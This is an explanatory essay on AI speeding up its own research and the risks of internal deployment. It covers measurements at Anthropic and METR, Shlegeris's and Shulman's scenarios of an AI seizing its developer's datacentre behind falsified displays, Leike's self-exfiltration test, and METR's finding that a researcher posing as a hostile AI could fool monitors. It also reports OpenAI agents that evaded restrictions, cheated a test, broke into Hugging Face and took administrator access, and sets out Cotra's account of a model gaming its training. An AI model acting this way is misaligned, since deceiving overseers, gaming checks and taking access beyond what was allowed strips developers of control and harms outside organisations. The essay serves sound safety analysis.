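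To double *S*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but the software does that research twice as fast. The time required is thus 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as for the previous doubling.

| Value of *r* | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Ten doublings take |
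|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | the same time | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 12, 24, 48 and 96 months | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. When *r* is 2, the doublings become so short that the equation gives infinite quality after about 3.4 years, at which point it no longer describes anything real. When *r* is 0.5, AI still improves itself, but progress keeps slowing. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, so a modest error in measuring *r* can reverse the forecast.

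### Limited computing power and slow experiments

The example leaves out computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and better software does not immediately give them more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI produced ten times as many ideas, most of them might have to wait to be tested. Like a task among the ten that AI cannot take over, this waiting could come to occupy nearly all of a project's time.

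How serious this is depends on whether thought can replace computing power. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments or learn more from small ones. Cunningham and colleagues mention an inconclusive attempt to measure this substitution from changes in relative prices.

A second difficulty is that many of the best algorithms found so far help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme version in which better algorithms are useful only while a company has enough training compute to exploit them. If the company stopped adding computers, the abilities of its models would eventually stop rising, however good the algorithms became. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. An AI told to make the best of a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms.

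AI may also help with only part of the problem. If training requires two expensive processes and AI keeps improving one of them, the other will soon account for almost all of the cost. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

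They therefore reject Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Fully automating research is not enough to cause one if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input limits progress. This is also a fair objection to the stronger readings of PASTA. It applies less directly to Davidson, who included computing power in his model from the start.

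### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of human researchers and computers stopped growing. Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve as research effort increases, how much research effort increases as AI improves, and how much AI improves as algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. The first quantity corresponds to *r* in the simplified example, where the product of the other two is 1.

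They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Based on past data, they estimate that the return to research is about 1. They estimate that algorithms must become roughly 15% more efficient to add one point to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, that extra point must make research at least 15% more productive. If the gain is smaller, the next point takes longer to reach.

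Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Staff surveyed by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, thought AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over roughly the same period, and 16 successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but are probably becoming stronger.

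Several parts of this calculation are weak. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and an individual's productivity is only one part of a company's research, so the true average may be below 9%. But an average over more than a year hides any recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The return of 1 came from an earlier period, when companies used little AI in research. The calculation also leaves out the revenue that better AI earns, which can pay for more chips.

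Forecasters had not been confident of a rapid change either. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%.

### Measurements at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to judge whether its models have dramatically accelerated its own research, which the company found hard to measure in early 2026. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, METR found that the judgement in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

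Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026 to describe the model and its tests, similarly concluded that the model was "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

METR examined Opus 5.5 before its release and asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a fixed budget. Anthropic described METR's results as consistent with its own finding. METR did not set out to check whether Anthropic was complying with its policy, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before both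 published it.

Six weeks later METR published a much closer investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year the company had made about two years' progress at the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

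METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the overall pace was 1.9 times as fast, that share implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's statement in September could therefore have been correct, though only narrowly. METR's range for the overall change of pace, 1.3 to 3 times, includes both a small effect and a very large one.

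Cotra, who now works at METR, read the evidence differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her as saying that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Much of this disagreement is about where to set a cutoff on an uncertain estimate.

METR also gave reasons why its index might mislead. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in research as a whole, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because the employees put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than its individual workers do.

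A company that switched to a useful new tool could work twice as fast from then on and never accelerate again, so a doubled pace does not prove that the loop has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' condition holds only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident in that conclusion.

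### Progress out of public sight

Evidence that AI speeds up research does not establish that the speedup will be hidden from the public. Research can speed up in full view if a company releases each model as soon as it is ready, and a company can keep a model private for months while progress continues at its usual rate. Karnofsky describes many AI systems earning revenue, which suggests that the public might see a good deal of the speedup.

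The investigation at Anthropic gives some support for hidden progress. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased models whose training Anthropic had finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times the old pace in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that a reader could still have explained the data from public models alone by a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise steady progress. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, but it is in the direction that worries people about internal use. At twice the old pace, holding a model back for six months puts the company as far ahead of the public as a year's delay once did.

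However, a company that keeps its models private gives up revenue it could spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that even small obstacles to releasing models would slow the growth of both revenue and computing power. A company that withheld everything could fall behind the competitors it hoped to beat. It may do better by selling a slightly older or weaker model while its researchers use the newest one, which would give the public a real but outdated view of what AI can do.

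Outsiders may also learn that progress has accelerated without learning why. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report, and METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence that had been most useful in reaching its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm the business and show other developers how to go faster. His second reason is serious, because the information that would let the public judge the danger could also increase it. But the same reasoning would justify more secrecy as the research became more powerful, and METR could see the evidence only because Anthropic had invited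 it in.

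## Shlegeris, Shulman and Leike on AI with access to its developer's computers

An AI system that does research for its developer has to work on the developer's computers, where it reads and changes the company's code and starts experiments. In a short forum post in June 2022, "The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter", Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that an AI would typically take control from people by abusing this kind of access.

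A datacentre is a building full of servers, and root access is the highest level of permission on a computer. Anyone who has it can read or change every file, start or stop any program, and alter the records of what the machine has done. Companies usually give it only to a few administrators. An AI with root access to every machine in the datacentre where it runs would control the programs its developer uses to train and monitor it.

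### An easy act with lasting effects

The AI in Shlegeris's story is powerful and useful but cannot yet manage without human researchers. It puts a backdoor in some of the datacentre's code and uses it to get root access. It can then alter what engineers see when they log in. For about a month, the researchers keep building more capable systems with AI help, unaware that some of what they see is false. By the end of the month, the AI is strong enough to defend its datacentres openly and have factories built. Shlegeris thought that if people died, it would probably be at this point, but that they would have lost control a month earlier.

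He contrasted this with a story in which an AI invents molecular machines and pays a stranger to mix the ingredients. Nobody has built such machines, but people often break into computers. Shlegeris called the break-in "zero-sum" because the AI takes control of something that already exists and creates no new wealth.

An AI could therefore take the decisive step well before it could defeat humanity. Carlsmith and Christiano had expected an escaped system to struggle against defenders with capable AI of their own. In Shlegeris's story, the defenders do not know that anything has happened, and the AI they would turn to for help may be the one deceiving them. The AI still has the difficult task of deceiving skilled engineers for a month while they keep working with the machines it has taken over.

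### Harm that is unacceptable even when rare

Shlegeris used "catastrophic" in a technical sense, to describe an action that is unacceptable even if the AI takes it very rarely and otherwise does what people want. He used a distinction Christiano had suggested between low and high stakes. When the stakes are low, each mistake does little damage and the developer can train the system to do better. When they are high, a single action can prevent any later correction, so good behaviour on average is not enough.

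Suppose that AI agents make 10,000 changes a day to a company's code, and that one change in ten million is a successful attempt to seize the datacentre. The agents would make 3.65 million changes a year, with about a 31% chance of at least one seizure. The company would face a large risk within a few years even though its AI behaved well 99.99999% of the time.

Shlegeris imagined a developer with a reliable but expensive way to judge whether a proposed action would be catastrophic. This confused some people, because if an AI could take over the world in one action and the developer could recognise such actions, the developer might ask it for a few enormously powerful good ones, such as solving the alignment problem, and check each of them. Shlegeris replied that he was not assuming an AI that powerful. The AI in his story cannot save the world in a few steps, but the developer's position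 is so precarious that a few small changes could make it lose control. The developer needs a great many ordinary pieces of work from its AI, and checking every one might cost more than the work is worth.

### How programming work creates the opening

The developer has given the AI the job of changing the datacentre's software, so the AI does not have to attack from outside. One commenter on the post explained that a malicious change would be hard for the developer to catch because a defender has to find every weakness, while an attacker needs to leave only one. A second AI that reviews the code might be able to warn that someone had probably planted a weakness without being able to locate it.

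The problem gets worse if AI is accelerating research rapidly, because people will not have time to study new software unaided and the AI may write code that they find hard to follow. A company could refuse to let AI write its datacentre software, but the commenter argued that this software would be less efficient and that outsiders with AI of their own might break into it more easily. Developers were already training large models on code in 2022, because a computer can easily check whether a program works.

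The same commenter explained why control of the datacentre would be so useful to an AI. An AI that controlled its own training could pursue aims its developer didn't want without being corrected, and one that wanted high scores could award them to itself. The developer's tools for examining the model run on the same machines, and so may any other AI systems that monitor it. If these safeguards don't stop the takeover while it is happening, they can't interfere afterwards.

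This danger does not depend on whether customers can use the AI. A company might sell access to a model and also let it edit datacentre code, and the model would have the same opportunity. Shlegeris did not discuss public release, but his story involves internal use because the AI does engineering work for the organisation that runs it. If a developer gave its newest model to its own engineers first, it would face the danger before anyone outside had the model.

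### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Shlegeris's picture was too narrow. An AI might instead take over a remote server, persuade a stranger to buy computing power for it, or threaten someone who could provide it. Shlegeris accepted most of these alternatives. The important point for him was that the AI would take someone else's resources to stop people from observing it or interfering. He wondered whether a clearer title would have said that catastrophic actions are mostly not "pivotal acts" in Yudkowsky's sense.

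Habryka liked that title even less. If people kept an AI out of the datacentre, it or a successor might still become much cleverer than them and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. He saw keeping it out of the datacentre as the easier problem, which people had to solve first. He expected disaster at this stage or earlier in most possible futures, and later in most of the rest.

Shlegeris answered that he was asking what dangers would remain once developers had solved scalable oversight, the problem of judging AI work that people cannot easily check themselves. He argued that a developer that was still in control and could judge its AI's actions would need to watch a very powerful system only briefly before it had done something that saved the world. He was assuming a lot, because a developer that can reliably judge the plans of a system far cleverer than its staff has already solved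 much of what worried Habryka.

Habryka also doubted that an AI would need to break in. He thought the most reckless developer would give it something close to root access, put it in charge of its own training, and keep adding resources unless it was openly hostile. He hoped people would try harder than that. If he was right about the reckless developer, security staff would have no intrusion to detect, because the AI would already have permission to do almost everything it needed to.

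Shlegeris later wished he had written that the typical catastrophe is an AI either escaping from the datacentre or getting root access to it. A year after the post he still mostly agreed with it, but thought the two outcomes about equally likely. He sometimes called them "escaping out of the datacenter" and "escaping into the datacenter". The distinction matters to a company deciding what to guard, because the company can watch its network for an escaping AI moving its weights out, but an AI that takes over the machines it already runs on doesn't need to move them.

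### Shulman on controls made of software

In Shlegeris's story, the AI controls what engineers see when they log in. He thought this idea came from Carl Shulman, who was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Shulman set out his own view at length in June 2023, in a two-part interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman said that most of the takeovers he worried about would pass through a period in which AI did AI research. He imagined a scientific community of AI systems running in server farms and using a large fraction of the world's computing power. A very large company or group of companies would run it, probably with government involvement. The systems would do all sorts of ordinary commercial jobs as well as research for their owners, so Shulman was not describing a model that only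 its developer could use.

Patel suggested that people could easily shut down something so large and expensive. Shulman replied with a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the systems behave well until they can take control of their own training. He compared this to King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him. They treat him badly once he has no power over them. His reply drew partly on an argument by Ajeya Cotra.

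Shulman did not think training would inevitably produce such systems. People learn from simple rewards such as food and pleasure, yet many would refuse a machine that gave them endless pleasure, because they care about their children and other things in the real world. He hoped researchers could learn by experiment which kinds of training lead to which motives. He was also fairly optimistic about building something like a lie detector for AI, since training is not aimed at making a model's internals hard to read.

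In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman worked backwards from a takeover. If AI systems are directing robots to shoot people, they are doing something that training would have penalised, so people must already have lost their means of correcting them. Those means are programs that run on servers: the software that updates a model's weights, the tools for examining the model, and the checks on what it does online. An AI that could take over the servers, perhaps because its developer had used it to design the next generation of AI software, could change all these programs and would then no longer have to hide its actions from them.

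When Patel took him to be describing an escape, Shulman said that the systems could stay where people had put them. People would keep supplying chips and electricity because everything appeared to be going well, a false appearance that Shulman called a "Potemkin village". Staying would also have practical advantages, since the world has a limited number of giant server farms and an openly hostile AI could not easily hide that it was using one.

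In Shulman's account, people could still destroy the servers, so the AI systems would need power in the outside world. They might act early by stealing money, hiring people who did not know whom they were working for, or threatening to release a biological weapon. Or they might wait while governments built largely automated armies to keep up with rivals they distrusted, only for those armies to ignore their orders. This ending resembles Christiano's story of the automated economy, but Shulman places the decisive loss of control much earlier, inside the server farms, where people might not notice it.

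His scenario assumes that every AI system involved would take the chance to seize power. He assumed this to show why using one AI to police another might fail, since the systems could all act together. It is a strong assumption. If even a few of the systems were trustworthy and had access to the same machines, the others would have to deceive or disable them too.

### Leike's test for escape

Jan Leike's *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) discusses whether a model could steal its own weights by copying them to a server its owner does not control, which Leike called self-exfiltration. Leike worked at OpenAI and published the essay that September on his own site, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Researchers had begun to test whether models could help make weapons, persuade people or find security flaws. Leike thought self-exfiltration was the key capability to test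 for where misalignment was concerned.

According to Leike, an owner controls a model if it can take the model down, restrict access to it, move it, or delete it. An owner with these powers can limit the damage from an accident by stopping the model once the owner notices. The owner usually loses these powers when the model runs on someone else's servers, even if it still owns the model legally. As a rule of thumb for the near future, Leike suggested asking whether the model is running on its owner's servers. He thought, as Carlsmith did, that an escape would be very hard to reverse.

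A model might escape because it had aims of its own or because a person told it to. Leike thought it could do so by exploiting flaws in the company's security or by persuading or tricking an employee. He did not think it would need to be good at training other models or designing weapons. Because escape would depend on the company's security as well as the model's skill, he wanted companies to test their models against the actual software and engineers guarding the weights. He wrote that the best models in 2023 were "still pretty bad" at the relevant tasks. Once a model was capable of escaping, its developer would have to show that it was aligned well enough not to make a serious attempt.

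Leike thought an escaped model would be less dangerous than Yudkowsky expected. He thought it would have trouble getting enough chips to improve itself, so newer models would overtake it. It might turn to crime to pay its computing bills, or interfere with attempts to regulate AI. This could do a lot of harm but wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe. Better security would make escapes rarer, but any model that still got out would be more capable and so more harmful.

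Leike's rule of thumb gives the wrong answer in Shulman's scenario, where the model never leaves its owner's servers but the owner no longer controls it. Leike's fuller definition fits the scenario better, because an owner that had lost control of its servers might be unable to restrict or delete the model. But the owner might not discover this until it tried to do so. Leike's concern also arises before release, because a developer that has published a model's weights has already given up control of them.

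### METR's assessment of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR examined the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term covers both an AI that hides on its developer's machines and one that leaves them. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the assessment so that it could repeat it at intervals without waiting for a product launch.

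METR divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three needed to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

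METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies, as Shlegeris had expected. They could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. An AI would need all three to deceive its developer for a month, so the agents that METR examined could not yet do what the AI does in Shlegeris's story.

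The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what the user had allowed in order to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power, which the agents in Shlegeris's and Shulman's scenarios seek. Models that learn from tasks lasting hours or days get plenty of practice at succeeding in those tasks, but they may never develop plans for years ahead.

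To test opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The models METR studied had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so METR thought they would find it very hard to evade the monitors as the researcher had. This protection depends on models continuing to reason in a form that people can read.

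METR disclosed the weaknesses of its arrangement with the companies. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and could redact what METR published about it. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR depended on good relations with them. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid enough nor relevant enough to its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stood by its findings. It expected agents to become capable of substantially more robust rogue deployments within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

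### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an unreleased model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about two months earlier. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring, and saw unwanted behaviour that its usual tests had missed.

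In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions belonging to other systems and deliberately got past a security check that had blocked it.

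OpenAI suspended access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging each action separately. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity, including one in which the model tried to get into other employees' computers without good reason. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the following weeks.

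These incidents support the view that a developer can encounter a new kind of failure while its own staff are the only users. The model was trying to complete its tasks, and the incidents do not suggest that it had a goal of taking control of anything. Internal use also worked as a safeguard, because OpenAI found the problem while it could still withdraw the model from everyone who had it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

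A much more serious incident was under way at OpenAI at the same time, during tests of several models' hacking ability. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. The incident mainly involved ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit software flaws. The agents were meant to work without internet access, but they broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

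| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal software service |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI did not intend it to have |
| 26 June | Agents get administrator access to the software service |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity disables the service; OpenAI rebuilds it, and agents soon regain internet access and start exchanging messages again |
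| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed passwords and break into Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents turn back to OpenAI's own network and gain full administrator access to a research cluster |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents; it starts stopping the tests, traces the attack on Hugging Face to them, and discloses its part |

The agents were trying to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer improperly, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, thought the agent "wasn't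 trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The attack confirms much of Shlegeris's argument. AI agents gained full administrator access to a group of their developer's machines, although they were nowhere near able to defeat humanity. The main model involved was for internal use only, so even the strictest tests before every public release would not have prevented the attack. But the agents gained their access during a hacking test with reduced safeguards, not through everyday programming work. The AI in Shlegeris's story also tries to hold on to power and to deceive its developer's staff about the state of the machines, and OpenAI does not describe its agents as trying to do either.

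OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting passwords, information and access that might be useful to the group. This is closer to what the early writers feared, because the agents were gathering power as a means to other ends. They had no apparent plan for using it beyond the test, and they sometimes interfered with each other.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* discusses a dispute over how to describe such behaviour. Some experts blamed a badly built test environment that a model should not have been able to escape. The blog argues that people who see anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point, even though OpenAI had in some sense told the agents to find the answers. Both descriptions can be true, because a better environment would have contained these agents, but OpenAI still had a model that attacked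 another company to pass a test.

The incident offers some reassurance on Leike's question. One participant in the forum discussion *But have the weights left the server* knew of no disclosure or other reason to believe that anyone, including OpenAI's own models, had taken weights from the company. OpenAI could stop the tests and lock away the main model's weights once it understood what was happening. Leike had predicted that keeping a model on its owner's servers would have this benefit, but only once the owner noticed the problem.

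Nearly ten weeks passed between the agents' first message and the alert that exposed them. One OpenAI team had seen some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the software service's failure in July did not know that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. The AI Shlegeris describes has to work hard to deceive its developer for a month, but OpenAI's agents went on for longer without comparable deception because nobody put the evidence together in time.

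OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, Shlegeris's organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Cotra, who had commented on a draft of his post in 2022 and now works at METR, wrote the resulting study with two others, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face and ends just as the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the six days that most resemble Shlegeris's story.

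The attack also led Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the company found that Claude models had left supposedly sealed test environments and broken into three organisations without Anthropic noticing at the time. One case dated back to April.

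## Cotra's and Karnofsky's scenarios of an AI company called Magma

In Shlegeris's and Shulman's scenarios, an AI secretly takes over its developer's computers. Such an AI needs a reason to want control and to hide that desire. In *Without specific countermeasures*, published in July 2022, Cotra explained how ordinary training could give an AI that reason. She made the argument through a story about a fictional company, Magma, and the one large model it trains, Alex. Karnofsky, who was her manager, followed in August and September with two essays about what Magma should do if it took the danger seriously.

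### Three assumptions

Cotra argued that AI would more likely than not take over if three assumptions held. The first was that companies would race forward, training the most powerful models they could without stopping before those models were able to defeat humanity. The second was that a training method already in use, which she called human feedback on diverse tasks, would need only bigger models and harder tasks to produce a model that could advance science by itself. The third was that companies would make a naive safety effort, working hard on everyday misbehaviour but taking only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

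Cotra thought the second assumption was plausible. She adopted the other two without claiming they were true, because conversations about takeover tended to turn into arguments about whether people would heed warnings, and she wanted to establish what would happen if they took no special care. In the LessWrong comments on *Without specific countermeasures*, she put her overall probability of doom from AI at about 25%. She did worry that the racing assumption might come true. She expected that if someone could build enormously powerful AI, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would try, and everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first.

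One doctoral student in machine learning thought there was a roughly zero chance that this recipe would produce an AI able to do all parts of research. Research projects can last for years, and good feedback on them is rare and hard for people to give. The known methods had worked on short tasks with frequent, accurate scores. The objection has weakened since 2022, because METR found in a 2026 assessment, which Cotra helped lead, that agents can now finish long software projects. But the student doubted that AI could do research where progress is hard to check.

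### How Magma trains Alex

Magma wants Alex to do everything a scientist can do from a desk. Cotra imagines that Alex receives a picture of a computer screen and responds with a keystroke. It first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. After that it practises tasks such as proving theorems, writing programs, answering questions and suggesting products to launch, and receives a score, or reward, for each. People judge much of the work and use automatic measures, such as the score in a game, for some of it. Some games give Alex a chance to cheat unseen, and Magma may score a dishonest win far below an honest loss.

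Magma's researchers also look for bad behaviour. If they find that Alex gives deceptive answers to certain questions, they write more questions of that kind, penalise the deceptive answers and use new examples to check that Alex has stopped giving them. Cotra expected that eventually no test the researchers could devise would show Alex behaving badly, and she called this "behavioral safety". The training would stop Alex from using prejudiced speech and from acting erratically, for example by deleting a whole codebase. Companies already made their products safer in broadly this way. Magma's managers could therefore care a great deal about safety and still feel that putting Alex to work was responsible.

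### Situational awareness and the training game

By the end of training, Alex has a high degree of what Cotra calls situational awareness. It knows that it is a machine learning model, how Magma trains it and who judges its work. Cotra puts a video game character, which shows no sign of knowing about anything outside the game, at the bottom of a scale of situational awareness. OpenAI's GPT-3 could say that it was a language model but could not reliably predict text about its own design and training. A dog may understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Alex is much higher on the scale, above a law firm associate who knows that drinking after work affects who becomes a partner.

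Alex would learn about its own situation through ordinary training. Magma wants it to design and train other models, so it has to learn how such training works, and every score from a human judge gives it some information about what judges like and what they overlook. Magma's staff would probably tell Alex that it is an AI assistant, because knowing this makes it more helpful. Cotra thought that removing all these clues would also remove much of Alex's economic value.

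Alex can use this knowledge to get better scores, which sometimes means doing what the judges will reward instead of what they want. Cotra calls this playing the training game. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by keeping quiet about the Earth's movement around the Sun. At Magma, Alex might make the supply chain noticeably more efficient from day to day while leaving it more exposed to rare and costly shortages, a risk people don't notice. It might also charm the judges to get better scores, as a barista charms customers to get tips.

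Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Alex does 1,000 tasks and the judges make a mistake it can exploit on 10 of them. An honest Alex gets full marks on 990 tasks, while an Alex that plays the training game gets full marks on all 1,000, so training favours the second. If Magma hires more careful judges and the exploitable mistakes fall from 10 to 1, the second Alex still scores higher, and it now has practice at fooling careful judges. Deliberate traps have a similar effect, because Alex gains by working out when a temptation is a trap. Even if Magma removed every exploitable mistake, the two strategies would score the same, so training would not favour honesty.

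A commenter called TurnTrout asked why training an AI with rewards should make it care about reward. TurnTrout noted that neuroscientists know stimulating the right part of the brain is intensely rewarding, yet they do not do it to themselves. Cotra replied that her claim was about behaviour. She said many different motives would lead a clever enough model to seek high scores during training, and she did not know which motives Alex would end up with.

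Another commenter, Not Relevant, thought that a model with an aim such as pleasing people would score so well that training would do little to push it towards pursuing the score itself. Cotra answered that on nearly every complex task, a model could score slightly better by hiding a flaw or telling judges what they want to hear. Not Relevant found this convincing, but still wondered whether a drive for reward would replace a model's other motives or be added to them.

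Ivan Vendrov pointed out that training changes a model in small steps rather than jumping straight to the highest-scoring one. If skill at deception also grows gradually, a model should try deceiving people while it is still bad at it, and the judges should penalise it. In reply, dsj argued that a model that understands its own limits could consider deception many times and decide against it each time, until it judged that it was good enough to succeed. The judges would then have no clumsy attempts to penalise. The model would have to judge its skill accurately without ever having tested it, which is difficult, though people sometimes manage it.

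Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a broader case against such fears in *AI is easy to control* (2023), and put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers have far more power over an AI than anyone has over a person, since developers can read and change every number in it. They also argued that training would tend to remove a secret plot, because training adjusts all of these numbers to improve performance and a plot takes up capacity that could go towards the task. They thought that models learn human values early and easily because their training text is full of those values.

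This is a good argument against a plot that never helps the AI in training. But in Cotra's scenario, the planning that Alex could later use for a takeover already earns it higher scores, so training strengthens it. Being able to read every number in a model also doesn't mean understanding them. Belrose and Pope have a stronger case about what the model learns early, because Cotra had no positive evidence that a model's early decency would not last. Still, she thought it risky to rely on training being powerful enough to produce a transformative AI but too weak to find a strategy that scored better than niceness.

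### Putting the copies to work

Once Alex passes its tests, Magma runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. It can run so many because training a large model takes an enormous number of chips, which can then be used to run the copies. The copies connect to the internet and work on whatever matters to Magma's profits, such as computer chips, robots and better software for training AI. Magma may let them trade, hire people or operate machinery remotely. It keeps training them based on how well this work turns out.

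Cotra imagines a single company, Magma, with PASTA, Karnofsky's idea of an AI that automates research. Copies of the AI do work that produces more and better copies, and decades of innovation take place in months. Magma's researchers become like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything up to 2022. They can no longer judge whether a particular decision about a factory in Tulsa is sensible, so they score the AI on whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

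At this point, mostly giving people what they want may no longer be the best way for Alex to score well. If Alex wants a high number in Magma's records, it can seize the datacentre and write the number itself. If it wants people to enter a high number, it can coerce them. If it wants them to believe things are going well, it can show them invented records, much as in Shulman's Potemkin village. Cotra remarks that this is easier to picture because Alex would have written almost all of the datacentre's code.

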